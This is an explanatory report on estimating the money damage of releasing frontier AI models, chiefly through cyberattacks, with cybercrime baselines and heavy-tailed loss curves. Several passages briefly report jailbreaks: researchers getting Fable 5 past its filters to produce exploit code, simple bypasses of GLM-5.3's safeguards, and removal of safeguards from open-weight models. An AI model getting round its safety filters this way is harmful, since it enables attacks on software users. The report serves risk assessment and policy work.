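# Estimating the economic damage a frontier AI model would cause if released

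## What an estimate of release damage measures

An estimate of release damage measures, in money, the additional harm that making an AI model available would cause. Companies, governments and researchers want these estimates mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because a model that helps a security team find software flaws can also help a criminal find them. Most of the work concerns cyberattacks, and a smaller amount concerns biological misuse.

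The question became practical on April 7, 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company kept it from the public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to partners including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws first. Anthropic added about 150 organizations on June 2 and predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

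A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI filters screen for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and redirect them to a weaker model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber filters, only to vetted defenders. The company's head of product management for research told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) that the timing reflected growing confidence in the guardrails.

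On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them past their safeguards. The government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. At each step, someone had to judge how much harm wider access would add.

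### A difference between two worlds

Marginal damage is the damage to expect over a stated period if the developer releases the model, minus the damage to expect over the same period if it does not. The second quantity is the baseline. Criminals steal and extort a great deal without any new model, so total losses after a release say little about what the release did. For one year:

Marginal damage = Σ (N × a × p × L) with the release − Σ (N × a × p × L) without it − B

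The sums run over types of attack. For each type, N is the number of actors who carry it out, a is how many attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the average loss from a successful attempt. B is the loss that defenders avoid because they have the model too.

The following figures for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, are invented. Without the release, 1,000 gangs each attack 50 firms a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $500,000, for a total of $500 million. If the release adds 200 gangs, raises each gang's attacks to 60 a year and raises the success rate to 2.5%, the total rises by 80% to $900 million, although no single factor rises by more than 25%. If defenders using the model prevent $150 million of that damage, the marginal damage is $250 million.

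The first sum has to hold defenses at the level they would have without the model. If defenders' repairs have already lowered p in that sum, subtracting B counts the same benefit twice. The size of B depends on repairs, and finding a flaw is only the first step in repairing it. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching them.

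B can also outweigh everything else. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organization GovAI, gives an example. Suppose AI lowers the cost for top state agencies of building a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) and helps defenders less. By the usual definition, which compares the costs of attack and defense, the technology favors attackers. But if those agencies don't want to release a destructive worm and defenders patch more flaws, expected damage falls, so marginal damage is negative.

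The factors on the attackers' side are hard to observe even after an attack. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two commercial models, often giving them only vague instructions. The uplift that belongs in the formula is 14 minus the number of companies he would have breached with older tools, and nobody knows that number.

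The dispute over Fable 5 was fundamentally about the baseline. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defense, but if the result holds, that bypass added almost nothing to what other models could already do, however dangerous the abilities behind Fable 5's filters may be.

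Some published estimates use a different baseline. Halstead and Righetti asked experts to compare a world with no further improvement in AI to one in which openly available models let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build the most powerful kind of exploit. The estimated difference, billions of dollars a year, is the damage from having the capability in circulation. It equals the marginal damage of one company's release only if nobody else would have supplied the capability in the meantime.

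### Release options

A model can be released in several ways, and each needs its own damage estimate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes them mainly by whether the developer keeps some operational control after release.

A developer that releases a model's weights keeps no control over how the model is used. Anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and train its safeguards away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open text models that people have altered to remove safeguards. The estimate therefore has to assume the model's full ability, plus whatever later users add, so a comparison with existing tools on release day is not enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning made misuse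 more practical for anyone who got past its safeguards. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss weights in August 2025, its researchers gave more weight than in earlier releases to the change relative to existing models, because they could do so little after publication (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

How large N becomes under open weights is disputed. In April, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a model of Mythos's size might need around 100 high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, which far fewer people can afford than can download a file. Lambert calls this a rough guess, and it applies to attackers who run the whole model themselves. Open models of mid-2026 were much cheaper to use. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute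 priced a long simulated network attack at about $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. By late October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, Lambert was reconsidering the April argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

For hosted access with safeguards, an estimate must also include the share of harmful use that gets through. In the scenario Halstead and Righetti gave their experts, five testers working for a week fail to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of topics, but ten testers working for two months find at least one, and the company then aims to fix it within two weeks. Attackers therefore get occasional openings. They might also steal the weights, since the scenario assumes security that stops most opportunistic professionals but not a determined state. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that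 open-weight models stay at the level of August 2024, which leaves blocked attackers with no better alternative. In late 2026 they do have better alternatives, so safeguards on any one model prevent less harm.

Restricted access, as in Glasswing, limits N to leaks, theft and rogue insiders while keeping much of B. Giving defenders a head start uses different options in sequence. In Halstead and Righetti's version, large software companies and vetted security testers use the unprotected model for four months while the public gets the safeguarded one, and then the developer publishes the weights. An estimate for this policy needs two periods with different values of p. The second period starts with the open-weight release, when some software flaws have already been fixed. The number fixed depends on how quickly users install patches.

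### How long the difference lasts

The marginal damage of a release excludes any damage attackers could have done with another developer's model. Suppose a release would add $40 billion a year in damage, and a rival will offer the same capability nine months later. The marginal damage is $40 billion × 9/12, or $30 billion. Losses continue at the higher rate after month nine, but the rival's model would have enabled them anyway.

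The simple multiplication assumes that damage starts at the full rate on the first day. If attackers take the whole nine months to learn the model's uses, so that the yearly rate climbs steadily from zero to $40 billion, the figure halves to $15 billion. The rival's terms of release also matter, because a hosted rival with strong filters does not end the marginal period of an open-weight release. Releasing a model can also shorten the developer's lead, because competitors can train on the model's outputs and arrive sooner. The estimate for the first release should include the damage from that earlier arrival.

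In an appendix, Halstead and Righetti argue that developers setting capability thresholds should count costs over only about 6 to 12 months. Their first reason is that open models trail the frontier by around six months, and attackers can switch to them and strip their safeguards. Their second is that regulation has tended to attach duties only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Each year, algorithms need 2 to 6 times less computation for the same result, and a dollar buys 1.6 to 2.9 times more of it. Models trained with less than the set amount will therefore reach today's frontier in under a year, and safeguards on the regulated models will protect less and less.

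Later evidence fits the short end of that range, at least for hacking. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this finding could not predict when open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in capability. That same month, the gap still looked wide on the hardest task. In a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 took full control of the target program in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

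The open-weight model GLM-5.3 then appeared. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) judged that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with GLM's maker, and a strong model is not necessarily equal to Mythos Preview. But if the two are close, an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have had a lead of about five months and, at $40 billion a year, caused about $17 billion of marginal damage.

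An obvious objection to this approach is that each developer can excuse itself by pointing to the next. Uren's article comes close to this objection when it calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle." For example, if three developers reach the same capability at months 0, 3 and 6, all publish their weights, and the added damage runs at $40 billion a year for two years, the total is $80 billion. The first developer's marginal damage is only $10 billion, because the second would have released the same capability three months later. The second and third add nothing, because the capability is already out. The three estimates together leave $70 billion of the damage unaccounted for.

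I don't think the objection defeats the short horizon, but it does limit what the horizon is good for.

The marginal figure measures only how much the damage would change if this developer held back. To estimate the harm the industry causes as a whole, an estimator needs to compare the total damage with that in a world where nobody releases, which is closer to what Halstead and Righetti asked their experts. The estimator can then divide the total among developers using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. Here, the three developers' shares are $35 billion, $25 billion and $20 billion.

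How much a rival model reduces the marginal damage also depends on how certain its release is. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) pointed to GPT-5.5, which people could already use. A rival that is only forecast should count in proportion to its probability of release. If there is a 60% chance that one arrives at month nine and a 40% chance that none arrives within two years, the expected marginal damage over those two years is 0.6 × $30 billion + 0.4 × $80 billion, or $50 billion, compared with $30 billion if the rival were certain to arrive at month nine.

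### What counts as damage

L can include stolen money, the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in, lost output, and deaths valued in money. The estimate should also include extra defense spending caused by the release, but on a separate line, since firms pay for it whether or not an attack on them succeeds. Spending that would happen with or without the release cancels out. For example, the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic pledged to Glasswing would not count toward the damage from a later public release.

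An estimate can change severalfold depending on which of these items it includes. For example, a manufacturer might pay a $2 million ransom, spend $3 million on recovery and lose $10 million of business, $4 million of which goes to competitors. Its insurer might cover $5 million.

| Measure | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss | $5 million | What the insurer pays |
| Economic loss to the victim | $15 million | Ransom, recovery and all lost business |
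| Loss to society | $9 million | Recovery, and the business that nobody else picked up |

The insurer's payment only shifts part of the $15 million to the insurer, so adding the two would count that part twice. The last row leaves out the ransom because it is a transfer from the firm to the criminals. Many people will object to counting the criminals' gain as an offset to the firm's loss, and a government whose citizens pay a foreign gang has good reason to count the whole ransom as a national loss. Ransoms also fund further attacks, but those losses enter the formula through N and a.

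Welfare loss is broader still and includes pain, fear and death as well as lost money. Halstead and Righetti point out that fewer attacks need not always reduce it, because intelligence agencies hack terrorists and rival states, and some of this hacking may be socially valuable.

Economists usually put a money value on deaths by starting from what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value of one statistical life is $10 million. Poor people can pay less, so this method puts a lower value on their lives. Halstead and Righetti note that early reports of the UN's climate panel set the value of a life in proportion to national income, which made deaths in poor countries count for much less. The same method would give a low damage estimate for a cyberattack that shut down hospitals in a poor country.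 Listing deaths separately from the money figure avoids this problem, but whoever decides on the release then has to weigh the two against each other.

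## What cybercrime costs now

If a model would raise cybercrime by 20%, the added damage is $10 billion a year when cybercrime already costs $50 billion, and $2 trillion when it costs $10 trillion. Published estimates of the present cost differ by even more than that. An estimator therefore needs a baseline in dollars as well as a percentage:

Added damage per year = baseline damage per year × percentage increase

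The percentage stands for the combined effect of a release on N, a, p and L. Nobody keeps accounts of the baseline.

The most transparent attempt to fill the gap is GovAI's *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which collected 27 estimates ranging from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. The original sources published only seven of these as global figures. The paper derived the other 20, mostly by scaling up narrower data.

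The estimates vary partly because researchers disagree about what to count. Lukosiute and colleagues count both hacking and crimes that technology merely assists, which are mostly fraud. They include fraud partly because many data breaches hurt consumers that way, when thieves sell stolen personal details to fraudsters. Their total includes money that passes to criminals, the expense of responding to incidents, and spending on prevention. It leaves out stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations and harm to national security, which are real losses but much harder to price.

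### How GovAI reached $500 billion

For businesses, the authors started from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), which covered 2,180 firms. Of these, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the past 12 months. Among those firms, 16% had suffered a consequence such as stolen money or lost files, and they put the average cost of their worst incident at £8,260. At $1.28 to the pound:

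43% × 16% × £8,260 × 1.28 = $727 per business

That covers only each firm's worst incident, so the authors multiplied by 3 to allow for the rest of the year's incidents. They then multiplied by the 1.4 million UK businesses that have employees, by 1.8 to bring in the public sector, and by 32 to go from the British economy to the world's:

$727 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 = $176 billion

They round this to $200 billion. The factor of 3 is a guess, as they acknowledge. Firms that noticed attacks had about 20 a year on average. If only the worst one cost anything, the factor should be 1 and the world total falls to $59 billion. If all 20 cost as much as the worst, the total is $1.2 trillion. They lean toward the low end because a firm's worst incident probably accounts for much of its loss for the year.

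For individuals, they used a 2020 survey in which Breen, Herley and Redmiles asked about 10,000 American adults what they had lost to six crimes, including card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. The average was $49 per adult, counting the great majority who lost nothing. The authors adjusted for inflation, divided by 30% because the six crimes made up about 30% of cybercrimes against individuals in FBI data, and scaled up to all US adults and then to the world:

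$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 = $207 billion

The report's table of inputs gives 14%, the share for 2024, but the calculation printed in the same table uses 30%. With 14%, individual losses come to $444 billion and the grand total to about $740 billion. The published figure may also be too low because dividing by a share of incidents treats the missing crimes as no costlier than the six in the survey. Investment fraud is one of the missing crimes, and figures in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) work out to about $118,500 per investment complaint, compared with $20,699 for complaints of all kinds.

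The last component is prevention. Three market research firms put global spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion, averaging roughly $200 billion. Some of that money pays for cleaning up after attacks, a cost already included in the business figure. There was no data on the split, so the estimate assumes that half the spending, or $100 billion, goes to prevention.

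The total is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The interval is the authors' judgment of how wrong they might be. They couldn't derive it from sampling theory because so much depends on inputs like the factor of 3.

### From one country to the world

Scaling a British or American estimate to the whole world by GDP assumes that cybercrime losses are the same share of GDP everywhere. This is partly reasonable because richer countries offer criminals more to steal, but countries also differ in how much business they do online, how well they defend themselves and whom they have provoked. Lukosiute and colleagues cite data from the security company Kaspersky showing that Russia and its neighbors suffer ransomware less often than the global average, probably because many of the gangs operate from Russia.

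Applying Britain's loss rate to the whole world could make the estimate quite inaccurate, but not useless. If half of the world's output came from countries where businesses lost half as much per dollar of output as in Britain, the business total would fall by a quarter.

The factor of 1.8 for the public sector is probably too high. It is based on British government spending equalling about 44% of GDP, which leaves 56% for the private sector, and 1 ÷ 0.56 is about 1.8. But a large part of that spending is pensions and benefits, which the government passes to households and which don't add hospitals or offices that could be hacked.

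### When a few answers carry the total

Most firms lose little or nothing to cybercrime in a given year and a few lose a great deal, so a survey's average depends on whether its sample includes any of those few. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the British survey had cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses. That category covers all businesses with 250 or more employees, including some with over 100,000.

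In a sample of 169 equally weighted firms, for example, one firm reporting a loss of £1 million adds about £5,900 to the average. The rest of GovAI's calculation turns that £5,900 into an additional $126 billion in the worldwide total.

The British government has since stopped publishing the average cost. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) explains that the average is not robust, because costs are so skewed, and that it could expose a company whose loss dominated the total. The survey gives medians and percentiles instead. Among firms that noticed a breach or attack, the median cost of the worst incident was £0. Among the 169 that suffered a consequence and gave a cost, the median was £560, and the top 5% of cases began at £15,000. These figures describe a typical firm better than the average did, but nobody can multiply a median up to a national total, because most of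 the losses come from cases far above it. So GovAI's business estimate can't be redone the same way with the newer data.

The American survey has a similar weakness. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of the $49 lost per adult, but only 1.08% of respondents reported losing money that way, or about 108 people in a sample of 10,000. Many victims of card fraud also get their money back. If a bank refunds a customer and then reports the refund as its own loss in a business survey, the total counts the same theft twice.

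### Police complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) adds up the losses that victims report instead of using a sample. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints. Reported losses totaled $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024, and fraud accounted for 85% of them.

These totals leave out most of what businesses lose to hacking. The FBI recorded only $32 million in ransomware losses for the year. It calls that figure artificially low because it excludes lost business, wages and repairs, and because some victims give no loss figure. *Who Pays?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a $15 million ransom paid by a casino operator in 2023 and a $19 million ransom paid by a law firm in 2026, which together exceed the FBI's total.

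Lukosiute and colleagues estimated a world total by multiplying the losses reported in 2024 complaints by 10 to account for under-reporting and by 3.8 to include the rest of the world. This gives $631 billion in direct losses alone. The factor of 10 goes back to a former head of IC3, who said that complaints represented only 10% to 12% of American victims in 2016. If victims reported 90% of losses, the total would be $70 billion. The same arithmetic on the 2025 figures gives a range of $88 billion to $793 billion.

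The high end assumes that victims who don't report lose as much as those who do, which seems unlikely. Suppose 10 victims lose $50,000 each and 90 lose $500 each, for a true total of $545,000. If five from each group report, the reporting rate is 10%, as in the calculation, and the reported losses are $252,500. Multiplying by 10 gives about $2.5 million, more than four times the true total.

### Vendor projections and economic models

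The most widely circulated figures are far larger. Braue (2025), in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*, reports a projection by the research and publishing firm Cybersecurity Ventures that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion in 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's economic output. The $12.2 trillion figure for 2031 is the 2025 projection increased by 2.5% a year, so it adds no new evidence.

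A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* traced an earlier $8 trillion figure to a report by Cybersecurity Ventures and the security company eSentire, and found that the report did not specify which costs it covered. The post itself points out that if cybercrime costs over a trillion dollars a year, anything that makes attackers 1% more productive does over $10 billion of damage, so many ordinary software improvements would, oddly, look like candidates for a ban.

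Companies that sell security products gain publicity, and perhaps customers, from large damage figures, which is a reason to be suspicious of those figures, as Lukosiute and colleagues are. A more serious problem is that nobody can check a figure published without a method. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same complaint about most widely cited estimates. But it also warns against assuming that cybercrime can't cost more than car crashes or petty theft. Having to be physically present limits how much one burglar can steal, but hackers can work remotely.

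Some estimates well below the trillions also exceed GovAI's. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), quotes research by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance suggesting that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. That is over twice GovAI's published figure for individuals. It is almost exactly what GovAI's calculation gives with the 14% share, though the match may be a coincidence.

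Economic models start from the value that attackers could reach. In 2018 the research organization RAND published three such models, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues have very low confidence in all three as measures of what cybercrime actually costs. The models behind the two lower totals estimate how much value attacks could destroy in each industry and add the knock-on losses in other industries, but they don't include the probability that the attacks happen. The $10.1 trillion model also treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields.

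RAND's $22.5 trillion estimate, about 22% of world GDP, comes from a model based on about 900 real incidents. The model calculates the fraction of revenue each victim lost and applies those fractions to whole industries. If 10 firms in an industry of 1,000 equal-sized firms each lost 5% of their revenue, this method counts a 5% loss for all 1,000 and overstates the total a hundredfold. RAND was estimating value at risk, so people who quote its totals as annual losses are misreading them.

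Lukosiute and colleagues also estimated what criminals earn, using the compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere where gangs force trafficked workers to run scams. Multiplying 370,000 to 500,000 workers by reported quotas of $25,000 to $50,000 a month gives $111 billion to $300 billion a year. But gangs may set quotas to threaten workers, so the quotas may not reflect actual earnings. The researchers therefore made a second estimate from the ransoms that gangs accept for releasing workers, reasoning that a boss won't sell a worker for less than the worker would bring in. This gives $0.7 billion to $35 billion. They suspect the true figure is between $35 billion and $111 billion, which would make the compounds a large part of global fraud, but the estimate doesn't cover the rest.

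### What a 20% rise would mean

Under GovAI's central estimate, a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year in damage, an amount that some AI companies have treated as catastrophic in their safety frameworks. At the low end of GovAI's interval, cybercrime would have to double to add that much, while at the high end a 10% rise would be enough.

| Baseline per year | Rise that adds $100 billion | Damage added by a 20% rise |
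|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (low end of GovAI's interval) | 100% | $20 billion |
| $500 billion (GovAI's central estimate) | 20% | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion (high end of GovAI's interval) | 10% | $200 billion |
| $10.5 trillion (Cybersecurity Ventures) | about 1% | $2.1 trillion |

The percentage increase should also apply only to the costs the model would raise. Prevention spending doesn't automatically rise by 20% when attacks do. If it stays constant, losses and response costs of $400 billion have to rise by 25% to add $100 billion. A model that is very good at building exploits may do little to increase romance scams. If it raised only the business losses by 20%, it would add $40 billion.

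Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the data are too incomplete and ambiguous to show an AI-driven increase directly, even after it has happened. Recent figures support this. Losses reported to the FBI have grown by more than 20% in every year since 2020, but we can't tell from the totals whether crime or reporting increased. The jump from 2024 to 2025 alone would add $162 billion to the high-end world estimate based on complaints. In Britain, the share of breached firms that suffered a consequence rose from 16% to 19% between the last two surveys. That would raise GovAI's business total by almost a fifth if nothing else changed, yet the UK government found no statistically significant difference between the two years.

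The FBI labels complaints that mention AI, and in 2025 it received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. This total doesn't measure how much AI added to losses, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, and some scammers who did use it would have taken the money without it.

Lukosiute and colleagues therefore propose watching for signs of AI use within particular crimes. Analysts would choose a set of typical attacks, weight each by its share of total damage, and look for AI-written code in malware, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in whom fraud operations hire. Instead of relying on a statistical test, a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would periodically judge whether damage from a given crime had risen by, say, 20%.

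## How large single cyber losses become

In the formula for marginal damage, L is the average loss from a successful attack. Insurers, data companies and listed firms have recorded tens of thousands of such losses. These records don't make L easy to estimate, because a few enormous losses account for much of the average, and the records are worst for losses of that size.

### What the records contain

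Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 69,683 American cyber insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Where the insurer paid or expected to pay something, the median loss was $83,000. One loss in ten exceeded $920,000, and one in forty exceeded $5 million. The median was about $38,000 for firms with revenue below $25 million and $283,000 for firms with revenue above $250 million.

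Insurance claims understate large losses. An insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, and big companies stack several policies, so one claim may cover only part of the loss. Verizon added deductibles back in but couldn't recover losses above the limits. Only 0.7% of the claims reached a limit, and Verizon judged that this made little difference. That is surely right for the median but may be wrong for the average, because those claims probably include many of the largest losses. For incidents that spread through a software supplier, the costliest 2.5% of claims exceeded $100 million, and those figures are coverage caps, so the full losses may be larger. A damage estimate needs the average, which runs to seven figures, but Verizon chose not to publish it.

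Companies such as Zywave (formerly Advisen) sell databases built from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on Zywave's records of more than 150,000 incidents. Reported losses from 2015 to 2024 had a median of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million, and the largest 5% were at least $32 million. The median is seven times Verizon's, probably because small incidents rarely reach the public record. Some records have no usable dollar figure, so *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024), which started from 165,545 Advisen records, dropped every one without a positive loss. The remaining losses are mostly direct, such as response costs, lost revenue and settlements.

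Company filings give more detail on single cases, but they leave out private firms, hospitals and government agencies. A firm's costs can also continue for years. For the data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, CSIS lists $221.5 million in short-term costs, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. Counting only the short-term costs would have captured about an eighth of the total.

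Published averages are hard to reconcile. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average breach at $4.99 million, up 12% in a year. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the insurer Chubb's average claim from firms with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled in 2025, from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. But Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that claim severity fell by more than 50% in the first half of 2025. The insurers have different customers, but averages like these would fluctuate anyway because one very large claim can change a whole year's figure. Even large datasets contain few such claims. NetDiligence (2025) pools 10,402 claims from incidents between 2020 and 2024, and if they resemble Verizon's, only about 260 of them exceed $5 million.

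### Fitting a curve to the losses

Analysts estimate losses larger than any on record by fitting a curve to the recorded losses and extending it. For the bulk of the data, they usually use a lognormal curve, which assumes that the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Two numbers are enough to determine the curve, and Cyentia's median of $603,000 and 95th percentile of $32 million imply an average loss of about $11 million, not far below the recorded average of $14 million.

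For the largest losses, analysts often switch to a Pareto distribution:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss the curve covers and α is the tail index. With an α of 0.7, a loss ten times larger is only five times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds twice as much to the average as the step before. The contributions keep growing, so the average is infinite. The average is infinite for any α of 1 or less, although at exactly 1 each step adds the same amount.

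The generalized Pareto distribution is a more flexible version, which analysts fit only to losses above some threshold u:

P(loss > u + y, given that loss > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

β sets the scale and ξ the shape. As *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) explains, a positive ξ gives a heavy tail, zero gives a light one, and a negative ξ means there is a largest possible loss. For a heavy tail, α is 1/ξ. That paper calls ξ the tail index, so a high index can mean a heavy tail in one paper and a light one in another. Here the term always means α.

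The choice of curve has little effect on estimates within the range of the data but a very large effect beyond it. Suppose we compare two curves that have the same median and 95th percentile as Cyentia's data. Above the 95th percentile, one continues as a lognormal and the other has a Pareto tail with an index of 0.7. About 1 incident in 35,000 costs more than $10 billion under the lognormal, compared with 1 in 1,100 under the Pareto tail. For losses above $100 billion, the odds are 1 in 3 million under the lognormal and 1 in 5,600 under the Pareto tail.

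### Published tail estimates

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) estimated tail indexes below 1 for losses from 2008 to 2020, largely regardless of business sector, and warned that this could make cyber risk uninsurable. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) also found heavy tails across risk categories and sectors.

*Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) found that a generalized Pareto distribution fitted better than a lognormal, and reported an index of 0.19. If that is the tail index, a trillion-dollar loss would be less than four times rarer than a billion-dollar one, which is not believable. The 0.19 may instead be the shape parameter ξ, in which case the tail index is about 5.4 and the tail is fairly thin.

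The most recent estimate comes from Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They studied events that hit several organizations at once. To find these events, they used a language model to read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those with a shared cause, which gave them more than 150 events. The Pareto curve they fitted had a tail index of 0.74. A lognormal curve fitted about as well, but they kept the Pareto because they wanted a worst case.

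Henderson and colleagues' index of 0.74 describes the number of victims per event. Insurance payments don't show the full loss, so they ranked events by how many policyholders filed claims, adjusted for the number of claims available each year. The average loss in dollars is finite only if the dollar index is above 1. If losses grow in proportion to victims, the dollar index is also 0.74. But if losses grow as the number of victims to the power b, the dollar index is 0.74/b, which is 1.06 at b = 0.7. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger, which suggests that b could be below 1. Their data therefore don't show whether the average loss in dollars is finite.

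They also extend the curve to an event 100 times larger than the biggest in their data, the mass theft of files through the transfer program MOVEit. They expect such an event once every 206 years on average and estimate that it would cost about $200 billion. The 206 years is an average over 10,000 resampled versions of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging waiting times makes an event look rarer than averaging probabilities does. For example, if half the fits gave a wait of 50 years and half gave 400, the average wait would be 225 years, but the average yearly probability would be 1.1%, or once in 89 years.

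### The cap decides the average

Take a Pareto distribution with a minimum loss of $1 million and a tail index of 0.7. Its average is infinite, so an estimator who wants a usable number has to choose a cap and count any larger loss as equal to the cap. With the cap C in millions of dollars:

Average loss = (C^(1−α) − α) / (1 − α)

For a cap of $10 billion, C is 10,000, C^0.3 is 15.8, and the average loss is about $50 million. Raising the cap to $1 trillion increases C^0.3 to 63.1 and the average loss to about $208 million, but the median loss stays at $2.7 million.

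No dataset gives the cap. Under this distribution, only 1 loss in 631 exceeds $10 billion, so several hundred recorded losses could easily include none that large, whichever cap is correct. But the choice of cap changes L, and therefore the whole damage estimate, by a factor of four.

| Tail index | Average, $10 billion cap | Average, $100 billion cap | Average, $1 trillion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
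| 0.5 | $199 million | $631 million | $2.0 billion |
| 0.7 | $50 million | $103 million | $208 million |
| 0.9 | $16 million | $23 million | $31 million |
| 1.2 | $5.2 million | $5.5 million | $5.7 million |

If the index is well above 1, the cap hardly matters. If it is below 1, whoever makes the estimate needs an argument about how bad a single event could get, based on things like how many computers share a flaw and how long firms stay shut. The largest past events are the best evidence for that argument.

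### What the largest events cost

The Xtreme edition of Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 of the largest loss events of 2015 to 2019. Together they cost $18 billion. The median cost was $47 million, and five events cost more than $1 billion each.

Estimates of cyber losses depend heavily on whose losses they include. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Henderson and colleagues use a figure of $1.7 billion for the outage, from a dataset by the insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer. The insurer Parametrix put the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies alone, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. For the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, the parent company UnitedHealth reported costs of about $3 billion for the year. That figure excludes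 the costs to clinics that went unpaid. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, mostly in lost production at the company and its suppliers.

WannaCry and NotPetya, worms that spread in 2017 using leaked American hacking tools, are the two events that matter most for the cap. Halstead and Righetti put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion, relying mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, the only one they found that explained its method. Crosignani and colleagues added up the losses reported by eight firms that the worm hit directly, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, which came to $1.8 billion. They then identified 233 customers of those firms and compared each customer's profits with those of unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry and country. Relative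 to the comparison group, the customers' profits fell by 1.3% of their assets, or about $7.3 billion in all. Together, the direct and customer losses come to $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars.

Four-fifths of that total is indirect loss, which victims' own reports would not include. NotPetya accounts for nearly a fifth of the $18 billion in losses in Cyentia's list of extreme events, or at most $3.6 billion.

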